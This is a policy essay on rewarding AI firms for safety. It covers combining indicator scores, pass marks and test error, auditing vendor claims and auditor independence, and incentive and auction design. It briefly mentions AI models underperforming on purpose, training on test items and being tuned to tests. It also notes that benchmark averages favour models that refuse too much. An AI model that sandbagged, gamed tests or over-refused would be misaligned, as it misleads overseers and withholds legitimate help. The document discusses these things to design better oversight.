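If robustness has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, A scores 86.5 − 28.5*w* and B scores 74.5 + 1.5*w*. They tie at *w* = 0.4. An employer who thinks robustness should have a weight between 35% and 45% therefore has no basis for calling either tool better, and could treat them as equal and decide on price.

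**Weighted averages** let strength in one property make up for weakness in another. With equal weights, a point of fairness is worth a point of robustness, so a vendor will improve whichever is cheaper to improve. This may be harmless for a tool that sorts office mail, but if any applicant can manipulate a hiring tool, good marks for fairness don't make up for that. The trust score for explanations had the same problem, since perfect stability compensated for poor fidelity.

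An indicator's influence on the overall score can also differ from its assigned weight. If every vendor scores between 94 and 98 for fairness and between 30 and 90 for robustness, robustness will decide almost every comparison even if the two have equal weights. Rescaling each indicator by its spread corrects this, but then a vendor's score can change because a new competitor has entered.

Overlapping tests also distort the weights. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and found that they measured three separate abilities, which explained 77% of the variation, compared with 47% for a single overall ability. One was strictness in refusing requests. Three benchmarks rewarded strictness and only one, which tested whether models refuse harmless requests, penalised it, so a simple average of all eight would favour models that refuse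 too much. A payer could first average the tests within each ability, making sure that excessive refusal counts as much as excessive compliance.

Data on actual use can help set the weights. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku answered 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, and requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common in a large sample of real conversations. By the proposed formula, the model would give about one harmful answer about self-harm and 900 sexual answers per 100,000 queries. (The paper reports a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.) These figures measure only frequency, so the payer must still decide how many sexual answers are as bad as one that encourages suicide.

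The seller shouldn't decide how separate measurements are combined into a score. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a vendor that offers airports two face-recognition systems with the same accuracy and the same conformity tests. One is faster, so it scores higher on the vendor's own index of "system operational adequacy", and the vendor charges much more for it. Passengers are queuing anyway, so the extra speed is worth nothing to the airport. Ferrario distinguishes a system's trustworthiness *profile*, the list of separate requirements, from its *level*, a single number that summarises them. A buyer who sees the whole profile can notice that only speed has improved.

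**The minimum** prevents a strong result from offsetting a weak one, because only the worst result counts. Tool A's vendor could raise its score only by improving robustness, not by making the tool fairer. Using the minimum is sensible if one weakness can cause most of the harm, but it makes the score depend heavily on the noisiest test.

**Separate pass marks**, or gates, also prevent a high score on one property from making up for a low score on another, and they can differ between properties. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for each use of an AI system, based on five scores out of 100: risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. A system used in a hospital, for example, would have to reach the threshold on all five. Regulators could set different thresholds for different uses and countries, approve a system with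 conditions such as a mandatory human veto, and use a weighted average for low-risk office work.

The proposal needs changes before it can be used. It defines "risk" as the expected probability and severity of harm, and "externality" as the size of the effects on others. As written, a more dangerous system would score higher on both and pass more easily, so both scales have to be reversed. "Externality" also includes discrimination, lost jobs and geopolitical effects, and scoring all of that out of 100 is much harder than comparing the score with a threshold.

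In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define 12 measures for AI agents, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Overall reliability is the plain average of the first three groups. They leave safety out of the average because an average would hide rare disasters. Instead, they treat safety as a hard constraint, which any deterioration violates.

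Their own safety formula shows why. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, which runs from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with minor consequences scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does an agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). Both would pass or both would fail a gate on the combined safety score, so a payer would do better to set a separate limit on the most severe violations.

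Anyone paying for a useful agent would also set a minimum success rate alongside the reliability average. An agent that completes the same 10 of 100 tasks every time, in the same way, under every disturbance, and correctly predicts which ones it will complete, would score a perfect 1 while failing 90% of its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues intended the measures to be independent of accuracy, and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases while accuracy rose.

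**Tiers** give firms more than one target. Papakonstantinou and colleagues model their proposed tiers on LEED, which awards buildings partial credits for energy, water, materials, indoor environment and site. A building can therefore reach a level without being perfect in any category.

Partial credits amount to a weighted average, so a building can offset wasteful plumbing with good insulation. This trade-off is reasonable for resources, but less so for an AI system that saves time and discriminates. A certification scheme could require every system to meet minimum standards on serious harms before it can earn credits.

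### An index of companies

Combining evidence gets harder when the subject is a company. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and gave a grade for each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The Institute then averaged their grades on the American scale, which runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

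Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), Meta with 1.32 (D+), Z.ai with 0.88 (D−) and Alibaba Cloud with 0.87 (D−). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The indicators include safety benchmarks, tests by outsiders, whistleblower protection, military use, lobbying, and whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. This breadth lets the experts consider conduct that no model test could reveal. But a government could hardly pay a bonus for endorsing a statement, and a company can't calculate what an improvement would earn when each expert uses private weights.

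Missing evidence also affects the result. Answering the Institute's questionnaire is one of the indicators, and the answers supply facts that aren't public. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of the nine companies completed the questionnaire. Those five took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the others may simply have lost marks for not answering. The rules of a scheme that pays firms should specify in advance whether missing evidence counts as a failure, or firms will have a reason to withhold bad results.

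Grades can change more than the evidence does. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, OpenAI scored 2.31, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. In the new edition it scored 2.28 and lost the plus. That could happen if just one of the seven experts lowered an overall assessment by 0.2 points, less than one step on the scale. The new edition also added two indicators, so the two scores don't measure exactly the same thing. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average would be 0.4/√7 = 0.15, five times OpenAI's change. This matters little for a headline, but under a contract that paid only for a C+, OpenAI would have lost the money over a difference that was probably noise.

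### Error near a pass mark

Any threshold leads to mistakes, mostly about firms whose true scores are close to it. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and the test has a standard error of 3 points, which is typical of a test with about 180 pass-or-fail items. A firm whose true score is 82 will fail about 25% of the time, and one whose true score is 78 will pass about 25% of the time. A firm whose true score is 90 will almost never fail. The firms close to the mark also have the most reason to adjust their systems to reach it.

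Adding gates makes a firm that deserves to pass more likely to fail. A firm with a true score of 84 on each of five properties passes any one test 91% of the time. If the errors are independent, it passes all five only 62% of the time (0.91⁵).

For uses where safety is critical, Saparning would also require the lower end of each confidence interval to clear the threshold. With a one-sided 95% interval, the firm would need a measured score of about 85 to clear a threshold of 80. This protects the public from firms that pass by luck, but the firm with five true scores of 84 would pass all five gates less than 1% of the time. Using four times as many test items would halve the standard error and raise the firm's chance of passing to about 43%. Like the upper limit on attack success rates, the rule encourages more testing, but it also favours firms that can afford it.

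The reward determines which mistake matters more. Wrongly licensing a dangerous medical system can kill people, so the firm should bear the burden of proof. A firm wrongly refused a small bonus loses little, and a payer might accept the measured score as it stands. Tiers reduce the effect of each mistake, because a firm that misses the top tier still lands in the next one. But they also create more boundaries at which a firm can be misclassified.

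A payer can also retest firms that score close to the pass mark. It should retest firms on both sides of the mark and average each firm's results. If only failing firms could retake the test and keep their best score, a firm with a true score of 78 would have a 58% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Averaging four tests cuts that firm's chance of passing from 25% on a single test to 9%, provided that each test uses fresh items.

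## Auditing the measurements

Retesting near the pass mark corrects for bad luck, but it doesn't help if a vendor reports false figures or tests a different product from the one it sells. Suppose the public employer has promised the vendor of the shortlisting tool a bonus if the tool agrees with a panel of recruiters on at least 93% of test applications, and the vendor reports 95% agreement on 2,000 applications. The employer needs an outsider to check that result before it pays.

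### Checking a claim step by step

The auditor first restates the claim so that it can be proved false: this version of the tool, used with the employer's own job descriptions and cut-off, agrees with the panel on at least 93% of applications like last year's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper on examining leading AI developers, favours writing down the questions, metrics and criteria for success before anyone sees results.

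The same model can behave differently with other standing instructions, another filter or another source of documents, so the model's name isn't enough to identify the product. The auditor therefore records these settings and checks that the employer's copy has the same ones, for instance by sending identical applications to both copies and comparing the answers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, wants auditors to disclose which version they examined, along with their methods and assumptions (CDT, 2025).

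The auditor then negotiates access to the tool. It needs to be able to run many queries, and it needs the vendor to promise not to keep the test items or train on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding "canary" data to the items, which can later reveal whether a model has trained on them.

The auditor can check whether the vendor's stored results are genuine by repeating a random sample of the 2,000 tests. If the vendor had falsified 5% of the results, a sample of 60 would include at least one false result about 95% of the time. If the vendor had falsified only 1%, the auditor would need a sample of about 280 to have the same chance of catching it. A language model's answers vary, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud. The auditor therefore reruns each mismatched test several times before asking for an explanation.

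Genuine results can still mislead if the vendor ran five tests and reported only the best one. To check for this, the auditor reads the logs of every run, compares them with what the vendor published, and interviews the people who ran the tests.

The auditor also tries the tool on new applications. If the tool agrees with the panel on 91% of 200 new applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to 95%, which neither confirms nor refutes the claim of at least 93% agreement. With 1,000 applications, the same 91% would give an interval from 89.2% to 92.8%, so the employer could refuse the bonus with some confidence.

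The report should give that interval and list what the auditor left out and what the vendor refused to show. When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as auditors in other fields do. If the auditor only noted the refusal, a vendor with embarrassing logs would do better to withhold them. The vendor may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor keeps a record of the vendor's objections.

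An accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days if the vendor changes the product. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on and stop being valid when one of those conditions changes materially. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, examine major changes when they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically in between. There is no agreed definition of a material change yet, so the employer's contract could supply its own, such as a new underlying model or a shift of more than two percentage points in the results on a fixed set of applications that the auditor runs every week.

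### What access can verify

With *black-box* access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to measure a gap in shortlisting rates or the success rate of an attack. It doesn't reveal which tests the vendor discarded, and a high score may mean only that the model saw the test items in training.

Partial or *grey-box* access adds things like samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, and the ability to remove every safeguard. The auditor can then confirm that the vendor ran its tests as described and see how much of the product's safety depends on a filter. If a chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests with its filter and 60% without it, anyone who gets past the filter can get many more harmful requests answered.

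Full or *white-box* access includes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its internal activity and, at the higher levels of audit, its training data. An auditor can search the data for test items, or look inside the model for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. But full access to one model doesn't prove that the company has no others. To check for hidden models, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to account for the company's computing power, because a large secret training run would leave some of it unexplained.

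Deeper access also creates a risk that someone could steal the company's model weights. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, as advisers do in corporate mergers. Software can also let each side keep its material secret from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with a framework called PySyft, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

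A payer can often avoid needing the deepest access by changing the test. For example, it can write new questions, which takes only time, instead of inspecting a vendor's training data to prove that the vendor never trained on the old ones.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. They don't rate how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

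| Level | Typical time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, black-box access, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Intentional concealment, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, grey-box access, logs, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
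| AAL-3, high | Years, white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

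The costs are rough estimates for frontier developers, and auditing a small hiring tool should cost far less. Even so, they rule out some schemes. A $100,000 bonus can't cover a $300,000 audit, but a $10 million tax credit could cover an AAL-2 audit every year.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, its authors expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. Some of them work for organisations that assess or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would gain from more demand for audits.

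They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a developer may control its flagship product well while running a riskier model internally. That scope makes sense for a tax credit or a legal defence that covers everything a developer does. An employer buying one shortlisting tool can limit the audit to the tool, its supplier's model and the vendor's procedure for updates.

### Certifying the firm or testing the product

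ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for how an organisation manages AI, and its certificate covers the organisation's management system. An auditor checks whether the firm has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks, monitored its systems and corrected problems. UKAS, the British body that accredits certifiers, has been developing accreditation for those who issue this certificate, under the general rules for certifiers of management systems.

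The certificate could show that the shortlisting vendor has a procedure for measuring the gap between men and women, but not how large the gap is. A product test might find a gap of two percentage points in version 4.1 without showing how the vendor will check version 4.2. A payer who wants a lasting improvement needs both kinds of evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) combines them in a "maturity matrix", which rates the process behind a system and the quality of its outcomes. The assessors also interview each person involved about whether they carried out their responsibilities.

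The EU is developing its own standards for its AI Act. A high-risk system is presumed to comply with a legal requirement if it meets the matching harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they released the first draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, for public comment, and they aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

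Legislators have since postponed the duties that these standards support. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, a European payer who wants to borrow a standard should check that the Commission has listed the final version, because a draft gives no presumption of compliance, and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. prEN 18286 covers a provider's quality system, so a payer who cares about accuracy or robustness would need the separate standards on those subjects.

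### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A competent auditor with full access may still slant a report to keep a client. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a remedy at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under state rules, private auditors measured each plant's pollution three times a year. The plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. Since a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

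For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, measured by these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

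Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution under the reformed one, so the change didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

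Pollution at the plants with reformed audits fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in their waste water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made the reductions. These plants were the most likely to be punished if an audit reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded the limit tenfold. The size of the fall depends on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

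Inspecting plants more often achieved less. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from increasing government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the plants got every part at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

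An AI scheme could copy these rules by charging every applicant the same fee and assigning each one an auditor. Back-checks of test results should be easier than in Gujarat, because a second auditor can run the same test on the same version, while a plant's emissions vary from day to day. Interviews and judgements about a company's safety culture are much harder to repeat. Random assignment also wastes effort if each new auditor spends months learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for such cases.

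The payer can also look for the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors. If many vendors score just above 80 and almost none just below, either the vendors are doing just enough to pass or the auditors are rounding up, and back-checks would show which.

### Paying auditors to find problems

Another incentive is a bounty for every unsafe firm an auditor catches. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theory model in *Both Eyes Open* to compare this with a payment that every auditor receives but loses if it misses an unsafe firm. The government in the model can't directly tell good auditors from bad ones. A good auditor catches 60% of unsafe firms but loses 1 unit of money before any government payment, because good tools and staff are expensive. A bad auditor catches none and breaks even. Firms see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to cut corners.

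The table shows an auditor's net profit when the bounty or payment is 1.2 units.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, bad auditor | Withdrawable payment, good auditor | Withdrawable payment, bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Raising the bounty doesn't solve the problem. With a bounty of 3 units, a good auditor would earn −1 + 0.6 × 3 = 0.8 as long as companies stayed unsafe. But once companies noticed the better auditing and behaved safely, the auditor would have nobody to catch and would lose 1 unit, however large the bounty. It would then stop investing, and the companies would go back to behaving unsafely.

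The withdrawable payment rewards the auditor for deterring companies from being unsafe. It only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing, which is 1 unit here. When companies respond to auditing quality, a good auditor receives a payment of 1.2 and keeps 0.2 after that cost, while a bad one misses unsafe companies and loses the payment.

Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers. They focused on conditions in which companies gain by cutting corners but society would prefer them not to. With the bounty, no auditor invested in good tools in the long run. With the withdrawable payment, many did, but not all. One reason is that a bad auditor collects 1.2 units for doing nothing when companies are safe anyway (last row of the table), so auditors can become complacent. The 2024 journal version of *Both eyes open* adds that combining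 the two incentives weakens the better one.

The model assumes that the government always discovers an auditor's misses. If it discovers only a share *q* of them, a bad auditor keeps, on average, *g*(1 − *q*) of a payment *g*, so good auditing is worthwhile only if *g* − 1 > *g*(1 − *q*), or *g* > 1/*q*. If the government relied on back-checking 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, the payment would have to be more than five times the extra cost of good auditing. If the government fined auditors for misses as well as withdrawing the payment, the payment could be smaller.

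A bounty could still work if the payer planted faults for auditors to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical contract in which the payer randomly changes what the auditor is monitoring and checks whether the auditor reports the change. Similarly, a payer could put a known fault into some copies of an AI tool and reward the auditors who find it, so that good auditors would earn money even if every vendor were honest.

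### Evaluators inside the developers

In late 2026, two leading developers brought outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

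OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A bonus may therefore fall due before a bad finding comes out, so a payer could insist on seeing the unredacted report before paying.

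Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The staff should learn far more than a tester with a few weeks of black-box access. But a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there by agreement. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may fear losing future work or access after an unfavourable report, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

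METR's presence at both companies also shows how small the pool of evaluators is. In other fields, rules treat a client as a potential threat to an audit firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that serves only a handful of frontier developers could hardly keep each client's share below that. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

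The White House is increasing demand for outside audits faster than this. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) dates to 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

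The Accord is voluntary, and its timetable calls for companies to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Companies hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform, which creates a conflict of interest. The government could reduce that conflict without new audits by paying a second team to recheck a random sample of the auditors' findings.

### Doubts about audits and the British plan

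CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk and the harms that most affect people, and could even protect AI companies more than the public. That danger is greatest when a lenient audit can earn a legal defence. CDT cites New York's law on hiring tools as an example of a scope too narrow to change behaviour.

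CDT also doubts that auditors have good enough tools. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* points out that tests often fail to measure what assessors want to measure, that nobody can easily predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

CDT's 2025 report acknowledges that a specific question can motivate action but says it should not crowd out broader inquiry. But a payer needs a specific claim to decide whether a bonus is due. The contract could tie the bonus to that claim and still let the auditor investigate and report anything else it finds.

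Britain wants to build an industry that can do this work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The science ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 British companies in the field, which produced about £1 billion in economic output in 2024. It projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI. These figures include companies that provide other kinds of assurance, and independent auditors make up only a small part of the total.

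Under the plan, a consortium would work towards an AI assurance profession, with a framework of the skills its practitioners need. It would also map good practice on what information developers should give auditors, according to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium's work on professional standards, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement (techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*). An £11 million fund supports new assurance methods, according to the OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026).

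Better instruments and access would address some of CDT's technical doubts. Professional qualifications are a weaker protection. Auditors in Gujarat already needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. But the plants still chose and paid them, and more than a quarter of the readings falsely showed compliance.

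## Setting the size and form of the reward

Even after an honest auditor has confirmed the shortlisting vendor's score, the employer has to decide how much to pay for it. A larger bonus makes the vendor work harder on whatever raises the score, but some of that work may not help applicants, and some may replace work that did.

### Pay for one task draws effort from others

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed salary can be best even when the tests measure basic skills well.

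In their model, a worker will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide it between tasks. Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week to divide between fixing failures found by a test and investigating users' complaints, which nobody scores. If it spends *t*₁ hours on the first and *t*₂ on the second, its work is worth √(*t*₁*t*₂), so neglecting either task completely makes the other worthless. An even split is worth 50, a split of 90 to 10 is worth 30, and a split of 100 to 0 is worth nothing. If a bonus rewards only the test, the team earns more for every hour it moves away from complaints, and it doesn't mind moving them. Even a tiny bonus would therefore lead it to spend all 100 hours on the test failures, so the best bonus is zero.

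Real teams aren't usually so indifferent, and sometimes work on one task makes the other easier. If fixing test failures makes complaints quicker to resolve, a bonus for the fixes also encourages teams to resolve complaints.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks, so that one worker does the easily measured ones with strong incentives and another does the rest on fixed pay. A government could similarly pay one organisation for test results and give another a fixed grant to investigate incidents. This is harder within a single firm, because managers can move staff to whichever task earns the bonus.

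Ownership also affects how large a bonus can safely be. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees also own the restaurant's future value, so they have a reason to look after the restaurant. An AI firm that is liable for the harm its products cause has a similar reason to do unmeasured safety work, so a payer can more safely offer it a large bonus.

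Raising the bonus for the neglected task isn't always a solution. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) finds that the best contracts put more weight on well-measured results, which biases managers towards those results. But it also finds that putting more weight on a poorly measured result would make gaming worse. An employer with a good robustness test and a poor honesty test therefore can't restore the balance by paying more for honesty.

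### How much to pay for an imperfect measure

A bonus can also pay for work that has no value. Gibbons (2001) gives a simple model of this problem in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. Feltham and Xie (1994) analyse a richer version, as does Baker (2002) in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*.

Suppose a firm can put effort *a*₁ into real safety work and *a*₂ into tuning its product to the test. The social value of its effort is *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and its score is *g*·*a* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. The effort costs the firm |*a*|²/2 = (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2, so each extra unit of either kind costs more than the last. The payer offers the firm *b* per point of its score.

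The firm chooses its effort to maximise *b*(*g*·*a*) − |*a*|²/2. It increases *a*₁ until another unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when *a*₁ = *bg*₁, and it does the same for *a*₂. So *a* = *bg*. The payment itself only moves money from the payer to the firm, so the net gain to everyone is social value minus the cost of effort:

net gain = *b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2.

This is highest at *b* = *f*·*g*/|*g*|², where it equals (*f*·*g*)²/(2|*g*|²).

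Let *f* = (1, 0), so that only real safety work has value, and *g* = (1, 2), so that a unit of tuning raises the score twice as much as a unit of real work. The best rate is then 1/5 = 0.2. For a less distorted test with *g* = (1, 0.5), the best rate is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

| | Real work | Tuning | Social value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = (1, 2), rate 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
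| *g* = (1, 2), rate 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| *g* = (1, 0.5), rate 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Buying real work directly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a rate of 1, the firm does as much real safety work as it would if the payer could buy that work directly. The firm also does two units of tuning, which cost 2 and produce nothing. An official who looked only at the improvement in safety would miss this loss and call the scheme a success.

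The payment should therefore grow only as the measure improves. Moving to the better test and raising the rate to 0.8 increases the net gain by 0.3, so the better test is worth up to 0.3. Raising the rate to 0.8 without improving the test would produce a loss of 0.8.

The best rate maximises the combined gain of the payer and the firm. At a rate of 0.2, the firm scores 1 point and collects 0.2, which is what its work is worth to society. A government that values only the safety work breaks even, and the firm gains 0.1. The government could recover some of that gain with an entry fee. Without a fee, it would gain most at a rate of 0.1, paying 0.05 for work worth 0.1.

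Goodhart's law applies here too. Until someone pays for the score, firms have no reason to tune their products to the test, so even the first test tracks real safety work perfectly. Gibbons credits Baker with the point that a good performance measure induces valuable actions, which a high correlation with the desired outcome doesn't guarantee. To estimate the effect of tuning, a payer could hire engineers to raise a product's score as cheaply as possible without making it safer.

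These results assume that the payer knows *f* and *g*, that the firm would do no safety work without the reward, and that the firm doesn't mind risk. A small firm that is averse to risk would need compensation for a noisy score, which lowers the best rate. The example also assumes that tuning is wasteful but harmless, whereas in practice it can make a chatbot refuse reasonable requests. If each unit of tuning did 0.5 of harm, *f*·*g* would be 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 for the first test, and the best payment would be zero. Finally, the example gives each kind of effort its own cost, so tuning never takes staff away from real safety work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it would, which is another reason to pay less.

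### Pass marks, payments per point and contests

Replacing a payment per point with a pass mark doesn't improve a distorted measure. Suppose the payer uses the first test and offers a prize of 0.15 to any firm that scores 1. The cheapest way to reach that score is still 0.2 units of real work and 0.4 of tuning, which costs 0.1.

The two rules have different effects when firms' costs differ. A firm whose effort all costs twice as much would have to spend 0.2 to win the prize of 0.15, so it wouldn't try under the pass mark. With a payment of 0.2 per point, it would still do half as much work as the first firm. A firm that has already passed has no reason to improve under a pass mark, but it does under a payment per point. Gibbons describes how H.J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, and how the managers changed the timing of shipments to make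 sure earnings rose.

In a contest, the reward depends on rank. This helps when the payer doesn't know what scores to expect, because a test that is too hard lowers everyone's score but may not change the ranking. The payer also knows the total reward in advance. But a firm far behind may give up, and one far ahead can relax. Contests also give firms less reason to share safety techniques, as Volvo did with its seat belt, because a rival could use them to win.

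| Rule | Reward for one more point | What the payer has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | None, except at the mark | What score is good enough | No reason to exceed the mark |
| Payment per point | The same at every score | What a point is worth | Pays for points the firm already had |
| Contest | Large if rivals are close | Which firm did better | Discourages weak firms and sharing |

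A pass mark is appropriate when a product that scores below it would be too dangerous to sell. If improvements above that minimum are still worthwhile and the test is hard to game, it makes sense to pay for each point. A payer can also combine these rules.

### A regulatory auction

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, combine a pass mark with a contest. Their scheme has four steps:

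1. The regulator sets a minimum compliance score and announces a premium for firms that do especially well, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each firm decides whether to enter and how much to spend on making its model compliant. This spending is its bid. It can't get the money back if it loses, which makes the scheme an "all-pay" auction.
3. The regulator tests each model on its own data and bars any that score below the minimum.
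4. The regulator pairs the remaining models at random. The firm with the higher score in each pair wins the premium, and both may deploy their models.

Without the premium, every firm that enters spends just enough to pass. Call this amount *p*. With the premium, a firm to which it is worth *v* spends

*p* + ∫₀ᵛ *z h*(*z*) d*z*,

where *h* is the probability density of the premium's value across firms. If every other firm follows this formula, no firm can do better by departing from it.

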